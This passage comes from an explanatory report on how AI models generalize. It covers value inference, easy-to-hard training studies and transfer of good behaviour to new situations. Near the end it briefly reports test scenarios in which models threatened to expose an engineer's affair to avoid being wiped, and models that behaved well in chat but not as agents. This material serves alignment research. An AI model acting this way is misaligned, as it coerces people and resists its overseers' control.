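On average, the models followed the value 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample. One asked the model to think step by step, and the other told it to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences.

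| Model | Original prompt | Step by step | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

Telling the models to follow values raised the average only to 33%. Having them think step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their short explanations often mentioned the superficial features. The rate was highest for tradition (51%) and universalism (42%) and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

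Larger models did slightly worse overall. In five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one followed the value more often in three, and the average difference was 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that size hurts, but it is also evidence against the hope that size alone would solve the problem. The newest of these models are from April 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the 30% figure may not describe current models.

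The models could recognise values in the options. When the researchers told them which of two values a user preferred, they picked the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring the value from the user's choices. That is plausible, although in the easier task the models also had no reason to think that the user cared about the superficial feature.

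### Whether the models were wrong

A serious objection to calling these answers mistakes is that the researchers designed the examples to fit both readings equally well, so 40 examples are no more evidence for either reading than 5. Consistent with this, the average rates were 31%, 30% and 30% as the number of examples grew. The benchmark therefore measures the models' inductive bias, as Ashkinaze and colleagues partly acknowledge, rather than how well the models learn from evidence about values.

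The bias may be reasonable. Someone who always picks the assistant with frequent updates may simply like frequent updates. Avoiding harm and correcting errors are similar aims, and most people presumably want both, whereas frequent and infrequent updates are opposites. A person who saw the same choices might well make the same prediction as the models. The human studies did not test this, because participants rated the features or matched options to values and never predicted a choice from earlier ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

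The experiment with explicit instructions largely avoids the objection, since the prompt told the models which reading to prefer. The models still had to work out which feature was the value. Human raters given definitions of both features could do this about 90% of the time for the features in the benchmark, though the researchers had used the same ratings to select those features. The models' rate of 33% therefore looks like a real failure, and it is better evidence against them than the original 30%.

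CoinRun suggests a fairer test of learning, which adds a few examples that separate the value from the superficial feature. Suppose a user follows whichever of the two they care about in 95% of such choices. Each time the user sides with the value, the odds that they care about the value should rise by a factor of 19. A model that initially assigned this a 30% probability should assign it more than 99% after two of these examples. If the model continued to follow the superficial feature, it would be failing to learn from evidence about the user's values that the original examples did not provide.

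## Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones

Hard questions can distinguish between rules that give the same answers in training, just as moving the coin did. A model that learns from easy questions might learn the rule "give the correct answer" or the rule "give the answer that looks right at first glance". Both rules produce correct answers on easy questions, but the second can fail on hard ones. *Easy-to-hard generalization* is how well a model does on hard test cases after training only on easy ones. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 started the current discussion of it.

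Their questions came from school science, mathematics, trivia, programming, chess and everyday language. The researchers had correct answers to the hard questions but did not use them for training, so that the hard questions could stand in for questions nobody can check. The results were mostly encouraging, but Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) later found in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that transfer from easy to hard questions is often limited.

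### Correct labels for some questions, or faulty labels for all

Suppose people answer school questions reliably but often get research questions wrong. They could train a model only on the school questions, where their labels are correct. Or they could label every question as well as they can and hope the model becomes more accurate than its labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) mostly studied training on faulty labels. They used a small language model in place of fallible people to label a set of questions, then *fine-tuned* a much larger model on those labels (trained it further after pretraining, on a smaller set of examples). On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the performance gap between a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The task most like learning a reward function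 was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, and on that task the larger models usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

A model trained on faulty labels may learn the faults. When Burns and colleagues wrote the small model's answer into each question, which made copying trivial, the larger model closed almost none of the gap. In another test, they flipped correct labels at random, and the model trained on them became much more accurate than its labels. Unlike random errors, people's errors on hard questions probably have patterns that a model can copy.

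Training on correct labels for easy questions avoids this problem, but the model's answers to hard questions then depend on its inductive bias. Burns and colleagues also tested this approach in an appendix.

### Chess puzzles and language tasks

The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess, which gives players and puzzles Elo ratings by treating each attempt as a game between the two. Burns and colleagues counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard and tried several upper limits for easy ones, from 800 to 1300. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 800 would solve a puzzle rated 2000 about once in a thousand attempts.

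The researchers fine-tuned models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles to predict the first move of the solution. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance over the whole test set, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the ones they had trained on. On the hard puzzles, however, the models did about as well as before or slightly worse.

The models were already fairly good at chess, because their pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher. Fine-tuning on easy puzzles seems to have shifted them toward the kinds of moves that solve easy puzzles. The puzzle ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty, because they reflect how hard people find the whole solution, while the models had to find only the first move.

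The language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues created some using models of different sizes. They defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. For example, if the smallest of four models was right, the second was wrong and the two largest were right, the question's difficulty was the size of the third model.

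They then trained models on questions below various difficulty limits, always with correct labels and the same number of questions. Raising the limit generally raised accuracy, so easy questions did not fully substitute for harder ones. Small models got worse once the training questions became too hard for them to fit. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well, but the test included questions of every difficulty, so this is only weak evidence of how they perform on hard ones.

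In a preliminary experiment, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which question in a pair was easier, then turned its judgments into difficulty ratings. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did very well on harder ones. They caution that noise in the ratings may have helped. If the ratings were pure noise, the "easy" questions would be a random sample of all questions, and the experiment would show only ordinary learning. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make some of them easier.

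### Four question sets and seven measures of hardness

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran a more thorough test with public models and four public sets of questions:

- ARC has 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from American schools, for grades 3 to 8.
- MMLU covers many subjects. The researchers used 1,746 of its multiple-choice questions, on mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science at high school or college level.
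- StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.
- GSM8K has 8,792 grade-school word problems in mathematics.

The study used seven measures of hardness, though no question set had all of them. Six reflect how hard people would find a question: its school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking it requires, the number of reasoning steps, the length of the question and the length of the answer. The seventh is how poorly a group of fairly small language models predicts the answer. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a result for one may not hold for another. Still, models did worse on harder questions by nearly every measure.

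The main experiments used Llama 2 with 70 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Others used models with as few as 7 billion. The researchers tried three ways of training:

- They put eight or ten questions with answers in the prompt, which does not change the model itself.
- They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 160 questions.
- They left the model unchanged and used 160 questions to train a simple classifier on its internal activity.

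The training sets had to be this small for a fair comparison because MMLU had only 603 college questions, and the researchers needed them for both training and testing.

### How much of the gap easy training closes

To compare easy and hard training, Hase and colleagues defined the *Supervision Gap Recovered*, or SGR:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions ("Easy"), after training on hard ones ("Hard"), and without any examples ("Unsupervised").

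Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right without examples, 55% after training on hard questions and 52% after training on easy ones. Its SGR is (52 − 40)/(55 − 40) = 12/15, or 80%. Training on easy questions is almost as good as training on hard ones, but the model still gets 48% of the hard questions wrong.

Burns and colleagues used a similar ratio, but their baseline was the accuracy of the small model that supplied the labels. Their ratio can therefore count knowledge the large model already had as a gain from training. Suppose the small model scores 30%, and the large model scores 50% before training, 50% after training on the small model's labels, and 60% after training on correct labels. The ratio is then (50 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 67%, even though training on the small model's labels did not improve the large model's accuracy. With the large model's starting accuracy as the baseline,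 the ratio is 0.

Hase and colleagues' main result is that SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. The table gives their estimates and 95% confidence intervals for Llama 2 with examples in the prompt.

| Questions and measure | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC, type of thinking | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
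| MMLU, education level | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 |

The evidence is strong for school science and much weaker for the other subjects. The SGR estimates for StrategyQA and MMLU are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and the margin of error for StrategyQA is larger than the estimate.

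The estimates are uncertain partly because SGR divides by a gap that may be small. On MMLU questions of mixed difficulty, ten examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. With that gap, an error of 2 percentage points in the "Easy" accuracy changes SGR by nearly 25 points. Testing on questions of every difficulty gave narrower intervals and estimates from 87% to 100%, but those tests included the easy questions. Model size made little difference, as SGR on MMLU was close to 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

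### Wider gaps and noisier labels

The step from high school to college is fairly small, so Hase and colleagues also tried much easier examples. SGR on the college questions was 74% with 8th-grade science questions in the prompt and 57% with 3rd-grade questions.

It is remarkable that training on 3rd-grade questions helped at all with college science. But the drop suggests that training on easy questions becomes less effective as the gap in difficulty grows, which matters if the hard questions are well beyond what people can answer. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers measured it on the same 603 college questions that led to the wide interval for MMLU.

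Hase and colleagues tested when people's mistakes in labeling hard questions make easy data the better choice for training. They assumed that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, trained the simple classifier on MMLU questions with various rates of wrong labels, and tested it on college questions. Easy data gave better results when at least 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

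Those rates are realistic. Experts get an estimated 90% of MMLU questions right, and at most 72% on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Training on easy data also gave better results than training on hard data more often than not when the labels were correct but the same budget bought twice as many easy questions as hard ones.

These comparisons varied how often labels were wrong, but the pattern of errors matters too. If people's mistakes on hard questions are consistent enough for a model to copy, easy data might be the better choice even when fewer of the hard labels are wrong.

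### Why a few easy examples might be enough

Ten 3rd-grade science questions can't teach anyone college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the models already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining and that the easy examples got them to use it, which is called *elicitation*, as opposed to teaching a model something new. On GSM8K, for example, putting eight worked solutions in the prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy from 5% to 56% without changing the model, so it must already have had most of the necessary skills.

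Hase and colleagues suggest that a model may have an internal representation of whether a statement is true, and that easy examples may get it to answer on that basis. This could carry over to hard questions because the representation would apply to statements of any difficulty. They did not test this explanation directly.

A simpler explanation may be that the examples only show the model the format, such as choosing one of four options. To test this, the researchers tried prompts with the same format but trivial questions, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread is usually yellow. If only the format mattered, trivial, easy and hard examples should all have worked equally well. In three of four comparisons, covering two models and two question sets, the best type of example did significantly better than the others. So format doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could still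 explain a large part of it. Oddly, hard examples from StrategyQA did not help Llama 2 at all with hard StrategyQA questions.

If the elicitation hypothesis is right, pretraining supplies the answers that easy labels do not determine, so training on easy questions should fail when pretraining has not supplied the knowledge. This might be why training on easy chess puzzles did not help with hard ones. The games in the pretraining data contained the moves that people played, which were not always the best.

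### Scoring solutions instead of writing them

It is often easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used this to get more out of training on easy problems. They split MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, into easy (levels 1 to 3) and hard (levels 4 and 5). They used the easy levels to train *generators*, which write solutions, and *reward models*, which score them, then tested both on 500 problems from all five levels.

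A generator trained only on easy solutions did almost as well as one trained on solutions of all levels. With 34 billion parameters and the better of two training sets, it solved 32.2% of the test problems in one attempt, compared with 35.4% for the other. But both failed on about two thirds of the problems, and smaller generators solved only about 10% to 15% of the hard ones.

The reward models offered a way to improve on this. Some learned to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, some whether the final answer was, and some both. A hard problem may need a longer solution or a cleverer idea, but many of the steps, such as simplifying an equation, also occur in solutions to easy problems. A reward model can check those steps without being able to find the solution. Even the reward models trained only on final answers seem to have learned to check steps. Their scores agreed more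 closely with those of a model trained to judge steps than with whether the final answers were correct.

One level 5 problem asks for the length in metres of a hallway that a robot travels down in 90 seconds, given that the robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The generator's most common answer, given 139 times, was 36. This is 90 divided by 2.5, a calculation that mixes up seconds and hours. The correct answer, 10, came up 99 times.

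The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. One solution with the answer 36 scored 0.00007, while one with the answer 10 scored 0.74. In *weighted voting*, each solution counts in proportion to its score, and the answer 10 won by 23.7 to 11.3.

The larger generator's accuracy rose to 52.5% with weighted voting over 1,024 solutions to each problem. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. Weighting helped more on harder problems, and Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. That seems plausible, but a majority vote already gets more of the easy problems right, which leaves the reward model fewer mistakes to correct. Reranking also couldn't help on the many level 5 problems for which the generator produced no right solution.

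A similar method worked for programming. A generator trained on introductory problems fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems in a single attempt. When a reward model, also trained on introductory problems, picked the best of 16 attempts, the share rose to 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three.

### Training on the reward model's scores

Sun and colleagues also used these scores in reinforcement learning. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on solutions to easy problems, then had it practise on problems of all levels. For easy problems, the reward depended on both the known answer and the reward model's score, while for hard problems it depended only on the score. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt.

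| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Easy solutions only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Easy solutions, then practice on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Easy solutions, then practice on all problems with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The best earlier result from reinforcement learning was 33.0%, for a model trained on all levels. Sun and colleagues emphasize that their model beat it using human supervision only on easy problems, but the difference is five problems out of 500.

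Most of the improvement came on easy problems. The final model solved 26 more problems than the one trained only on easy solutions, 23 of them easy and three hard. With a different reinforcement learning method, adding hard problems scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. Answers to hard problems also influenced training slightly, because the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on 500 separate problems from all levels.

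The reranking results are therefore better evidence of easy-to-hard generalization than the reinforcement learning results. It is also unclear how far reward models like these can extrapolate. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that existing reward models typically failed on math problems harder than those in the standard question sets, though one trained on human judgments of individual steps did better.

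### Known answers and leaked questions

All of these experiments needed hard questions with known answers to measure the models' accuracy. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people can't answer reliably no matter how hard they try, such as unsolved problems in science. Contested questions about values differ even more from the questions they tested.

Testing on questions with known answers could also hide a failure. A model might learn to give the answer a knowledgeable person would give rather than the correct answer, a risk Burns and colleagues discuss for models that surpass people. These two rules differ only on questions that experts get wrong, so a test built on answers experts already know can hardly distinguish them.

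The test questions may also have been in the pretraining data. Hase and colleagues could not check this for the models they used, and one model, Qwen, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. If a model has memorized the answers to hard questions, a few easy examples may simply prompt it to recall those answers. SGR would then be high even if the model had not generalized. Hase and colleagues recommend using test questions that are private or were written after the model's pretraining.

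New questions would only partly solve this, because pretraining data also contain many similar questions and explanations. A model that surpasses people may have knowledge that nobody expressed in its training data, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit. They tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. They trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity, using labels from a weaker model that was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier was right 64.2% of the time, while the best result with correct labels was 74.9%. So some elicitation is possible even when pretraining includes no examples of the task, although this experiment used faulty labels on all the images rather than correct labels on easy ones.

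## Why later experiments found weaker transfer

If training on easy examples only gets a model to use knowledge it already has, it should help with questions of every difficulty. Kordi and colleagues tested this on a finer scale of difficulty than earlier researchers and found that training usually helped less the more the test questions differed in difficulty from the training questions. Other researchers found that hard questions made the best training data, or that difficulty hardly mattered. These groups were often measuring different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

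### Rating questions by how models answer them

Hase and colleagues mostly rated questions by how hard people would find them. Kordi and colleagues measured how hard questions are for language models, using the answers that models had given on a public leaderboard. They used six sets of questions, three of which (ARC, GSM8K and MATH) also appeared in the earlier experiments. The others were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and MuSR, which asks about long stories such as murder mysteries. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each set.

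To turn these answers into ratings, Kordi and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. The simplest version gives each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if its ability is 2 points higher and 12% if it is 2 points lower. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of right and wrong answers. The noisy-rationality model has the same form, but uses a difference in value instead of the difference between ability and difficulty.

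The experiment used only the order of the questions. If every model has answered every question in a set, this version of the formula gives the same order as simply ranking the questions by the share of models that got them right. More elaborate versions allow for lucky guesses, or for questions that separate strong models from weak ones especially sharply. Kordi and colleagues tried several of these and rejected them. One put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale.

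The ratings seem reliable. Ratings based on only a quarter of the models put the questions in almost exactly the same order, and two newer models that had not contributed to the ratings also did worse on the questions rated harder.

### Gains that fade with distance

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of the six question sets by difficulty and split it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine, a design that requires 420 rounds of fine-tuning. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and were already *instruction-tuned*, meaning that their developers had trained them to follow instructions after pretraining. The researchers compared each score with the same model's score before this fine-tuning.

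The largest gains were usually in the bins next to the one used for training. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model improved on other easy questions after training on the easiest bin, but the benefit shrank quickly in the harder half of the scale. At larger distances, models sometimes did worse than before training, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy questions.

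On ARC, training on any bin had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across much of the scale, while the Llama models mostly did not. Larger models scored higher overall, but their gains did not extend any further.

Some bins were very small. ARC had 117 questions in each and MuSR about 76, compared with about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. A score of 80% on 117 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so many of the individual gains and losses may be noise. The evidence for fading is that the same pattern appears in many models and several sets. Kordi and colleagues left two other sets out of their main results because those sets had fewer than 55 questions per bin and the models learned little from them.

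They also found that people and models often struggle with different questions. One third-grade science question asks what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest bin, and two models with over 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in the easiest bin. The table shows some of the correlations between measures of difficulty for people and difficulty ratings from models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

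| Questions | Measure of difficulty for people | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Length of the question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

Length is a crude measure of how hard people find a question, so the negative figure for MMLU-Pro is not very surprising. The weak results for school grade and expert ratings on ARC are more informative, because those measures are closer to human judgments of difficulty.

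### When similar or harder questions worked best

Ding, Deng and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024). They split questions into seven levels of difficulty, trained a model on each level, and measured how much better or worse it scored than a model trained on the same number of questions of mixed difficulty. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics and GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model, already trained on chess games, on chess puzzles. In all three cases, training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. The benefit extended further across difficulty levels in chess than in mathematics. On the two mathematics sets, training only on difficult problems was much worse than training on a mixture.

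Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached a different conclusion using a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then favours the answers that scored above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a value of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every answer gets a value of 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

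This makes easy problems poor training data. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all eight answers right about 92% of the time. If it solves the problem only 30% of the time, all eight answers will get the same score about 6% of the time. Pikus and colleagues rated each problem by how often the model failed it before training, then trained the model on a tenth of the available problems, using four different ways to choose them. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on GSM8K test problems.

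| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The last row supports their explanation. Llama started out much weaker at these problems, so it still failed some of the easiest ones and could learn from them. As a result, the choice of problems made little difference. For Qwen3 4B, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest problems produced a mix of right and wrong answers, compared with 34.1% on the hardest.

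Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems generalizes better to problems harder than any in training. The evidence is very weak. They tested Qwen3 4B on 15 problems from a competition, with eight attempts at each. The model solved five before training, five after training on easy problems and six after training on hard ones, so the claim depends on a single problem.

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from hard questions to easy ones. They built pairs of questions in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does and more. One easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three. Its harder partner adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. A model's *consistency* is the probability that it gets the easier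 question right, given that it got the harder one right. Before any further training, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B solved 38% of the harder mathematics questions and 78% of the easier ones, with a consistency of 87%.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share that needed many reasoning steps. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy produced more consistency than hard problems alone. A model can become more consistent without getting better at hard questions, so this finding doesn't conflict with Hase and colleagues' result.

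In both studies, the benefit of hard data came from hard questions with correct answers. Someone who trains on easy cases because nobody can reliably label the hard ones doesn't have such data.

### New forms of the same problem

Questions can also differ in form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had models work out the shortest time needed to finish a task. If potatoes take 20 minutes to boil, onions take 5 minutes to chop, and both must be ready before 10 minutes of roasting, the answer is 30 minutes, because the chopping can happen during the boiling. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph of steps and as computer code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

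Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with problems written in ordinary language, and it sometimes made models worse. After training on graphs, one small model didn't recognise that a word problem had the same structure, and just added up all the times. This happened with four training methods, including GRPO.

Transfer to harder problems in the same form was much better. Lin and colleagues measured a problem's complexity by counting the steps and links in its graph. They trained models only on problems with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them on more complex ones. Three of the four methods improved performance on the harder problems, and GRPO improved it most. Fine-tuning on final answers without any reasoning did not improve it. Accuracy still fell as complexity rose.

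These results separate two senses of "hard" introduced at the start of the report. A longer planning problem is more difficult to check, while the same problem in a new form is unfamiliar. The models did better on longer problems than on problems in a new form, though people who understand the procedure would probably find the change of form trivial.

Training on graphs did help when the model then trained on ordinary language for just as long. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that spent 40 training steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the problems stated in words, compared with 69.8% when all 80 steps were on ordinary language. With the order reversed, it solved only 43.1%.

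### When difficulty hardly mattered

In *on-policy distillation*, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher estimates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) was. Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher rated as more probable than the student did, and less likely to write the others. The student gets feedback on every token, and this requires no answer key, so it works even on problems that neither model can solve.

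Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, made three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems for this kind of training. The first set contained problems the teacher had solved on all four attempts, the second contained problems it had failed on all four, and the third was a random sample. For every teacher-student pair, training on each set led to nearly the same final accuracy. Even training on grade-school problems produced over 80% of the improvement from the random sample.

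The relationship between teacher and student mattered more. When both came from the same original model, the student nearly matched the teacher, even on Chinese problems after training in English. A stronger teacher from a different original model produced a weaker student. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems.

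That fits the elicitation hypothesis well, since a teacher that shares the student's origin may mostly be helping it use abilities it already has. But easy problems worked because the feedback came from teachers that were already better than their students at the hard test problems. Such a teacher may not exist when no one can solve the hard cases.

### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found stronger transfer because of how they measured difficulty. If difficulty for people were unrelated to difficulty for models, the questions that people find easy would be spread evenly across the ten bins of model difficulty. Training on them would amount to training on a random mixture, so it would also work on questions that people find hard.

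This is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. Hase and colleagues' models did worse on questions that people find harder, so the two kinds of difficulty were somewhat related. Easy training data also worked well when Hase and colleagues rated questions by how poorly smaller models predicted the answers. Ding and colleagues found that gains clustered around the training difficulty in competition mathematics and chess, where they based difficulty ratings on people's results.

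When a model learns from easy cases, difficulty for people matters more than difficulty for models, because it determines which labels are trustworthy. If many questions that are easy for people are hard for models, trustworthy labels cover more of what the model needs to learn. Hase and colleagues' result would then be useful even if it came partly from a mismatch between the two measures. But this advantage may disappear for questions that are hard for both people and models.

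Kordi and colleagues' MATH experiment used only problems from level 5, the hardest. Its "easy" bins therefore contain problems that Sun and colleagues counted as hard, and it did not test whether training on levels 1 to 3 helps with levels 4 and 5.

### Distance and training method

The ten bins let Kordi and colleagues test larger gaps in difficulty than a simple split into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues had also seen transfer weaken when they trained on 3rd-grade questions instead of 8th-grade ones, so the two studies' results agree that the size of the gap affects transfer.

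However, distance doesn't fully explain why one group found strong transfer and the other found weak transfer. For several of their measures, Hase and colleagues trained on the easiest 30% of questions and tested on the hardest 30%. Kordi and colleagues found little benefit from the corresponding split, training on the lowest three bins and testing on the highest three.

The groups also trained their models differently. Hase and colleagues' main results came from examples in the prompt, whereas Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters and went through each bin five times. Some bins had about a hundred questions, so a model could easily learn habits that helped on those questions but hurt it on others. Hase and colleagues also found some sign of this when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. Easy data remained nearly as good as hard data on three of their datasets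 but did less well on GSM8K.

GRPO did best on harder planning problems in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but it gained little from easy problems in Pikus and colleagues'. These results are too mixed to conclude that reinforcement learning transfers well and supervised fine-tuning badly. They are compatible if the small models in Lin and colleagues' experiment still made mistakes on the easy problems, because GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

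### Different baselines

The groups also used different comparisons. For example, a model might get 60% of hard questions right before training, 62% after training on easy questions, 62.5% after training on hard ones and 64% after training on a mixture.

- Hase and colleagues would report a Supervision Gap Recovered of 80%.
- Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 2 percentage points.
- Ding and colleagues would report a loss of 2 points, because easy training did worse than the mixture.

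All three descriptions are correct, but the first sounds like a success, the second like a minor improvement and the third like a failure. High recovery doesn't mean that training on easy cases helped much, since training on hard cases may not have helped much either.

The starting models may matter even more. Hase and colleagues' main results came from the base version of Llama 2, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Ten examples raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC, and eight raised it from 62.4% to 70.0% on StrategyQA. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, and that tuning may already have elicited much of what easy examples could. This would explain why their models gained almost nothing on ARC from any bin.

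This is an inference, and Kordi and colleagues did not test it by repeating their experiment with base models. Their work with MATH gives it some support. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the problems made every model significantly worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by the models. Further training can evidently damage a model that already performs well, and this might account for some of the scores that fell below the starting point. It would not by itself explain why gains faded with distance.

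Pikus and colleagues' results count against the inference, because their models were also instruction-tuned and still gained up to 40 points on GSM8K. But Qwen3 4B initially failed most of its attempts at about 40% of a sample of these grade-school problems. That is surprisingly poor, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to format its answers as required. The amount left to elicit after instruction tuning may vary widely between tasks.

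### The claim that survives

These results are consistent with the claim that training on easier questions can help a model with somewhat harder questions of the same kind, provided it already has most of the ability it needs. They contradict the stronger claim that easy data are generally almost as good as hard data. That claim held for Hase and colleagues' models and questions, but other researchers found much less transfer with different models, larger gaps in difficulty or new forms of the same problem. The studies also do not support a general rule that hard data are best, since mixtures sometimes did better and difficulty made almost no difference in distillation.

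Researchers have to measure how far the modest claim holds for each model and task, because a high score on easy questions doesn't show this. If trustworthy answers are available only up to some level of difficulty, researchers can still train on easier questions and test on progressively harder ones up to that level. A steady decline in performance would be a warning about questions beyond it. Stable performance would be encouraging, but the model might still fail at the next level of difficulty, either because it lacks the necessary ability or because the problem takes an unfamiliar form.

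## Training good behaviour in some situations and testing it in distant ones

A model may know what good behaviour is and still behave badly. Developers can't train it on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. Three studies from 2026 measured how far it carries over in language models. The training and test situations often had little in common on the surface. For example, one model was trained on conversations about health and then tested for cheating at programming.

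### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model handling a company's email learned that an engineer was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that almost all the examples that taught Claude to avoid harm were ordinary chats in which it had no tools, such as the ability to send email. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Questionnaire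 Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar case, in which standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not as an agent.

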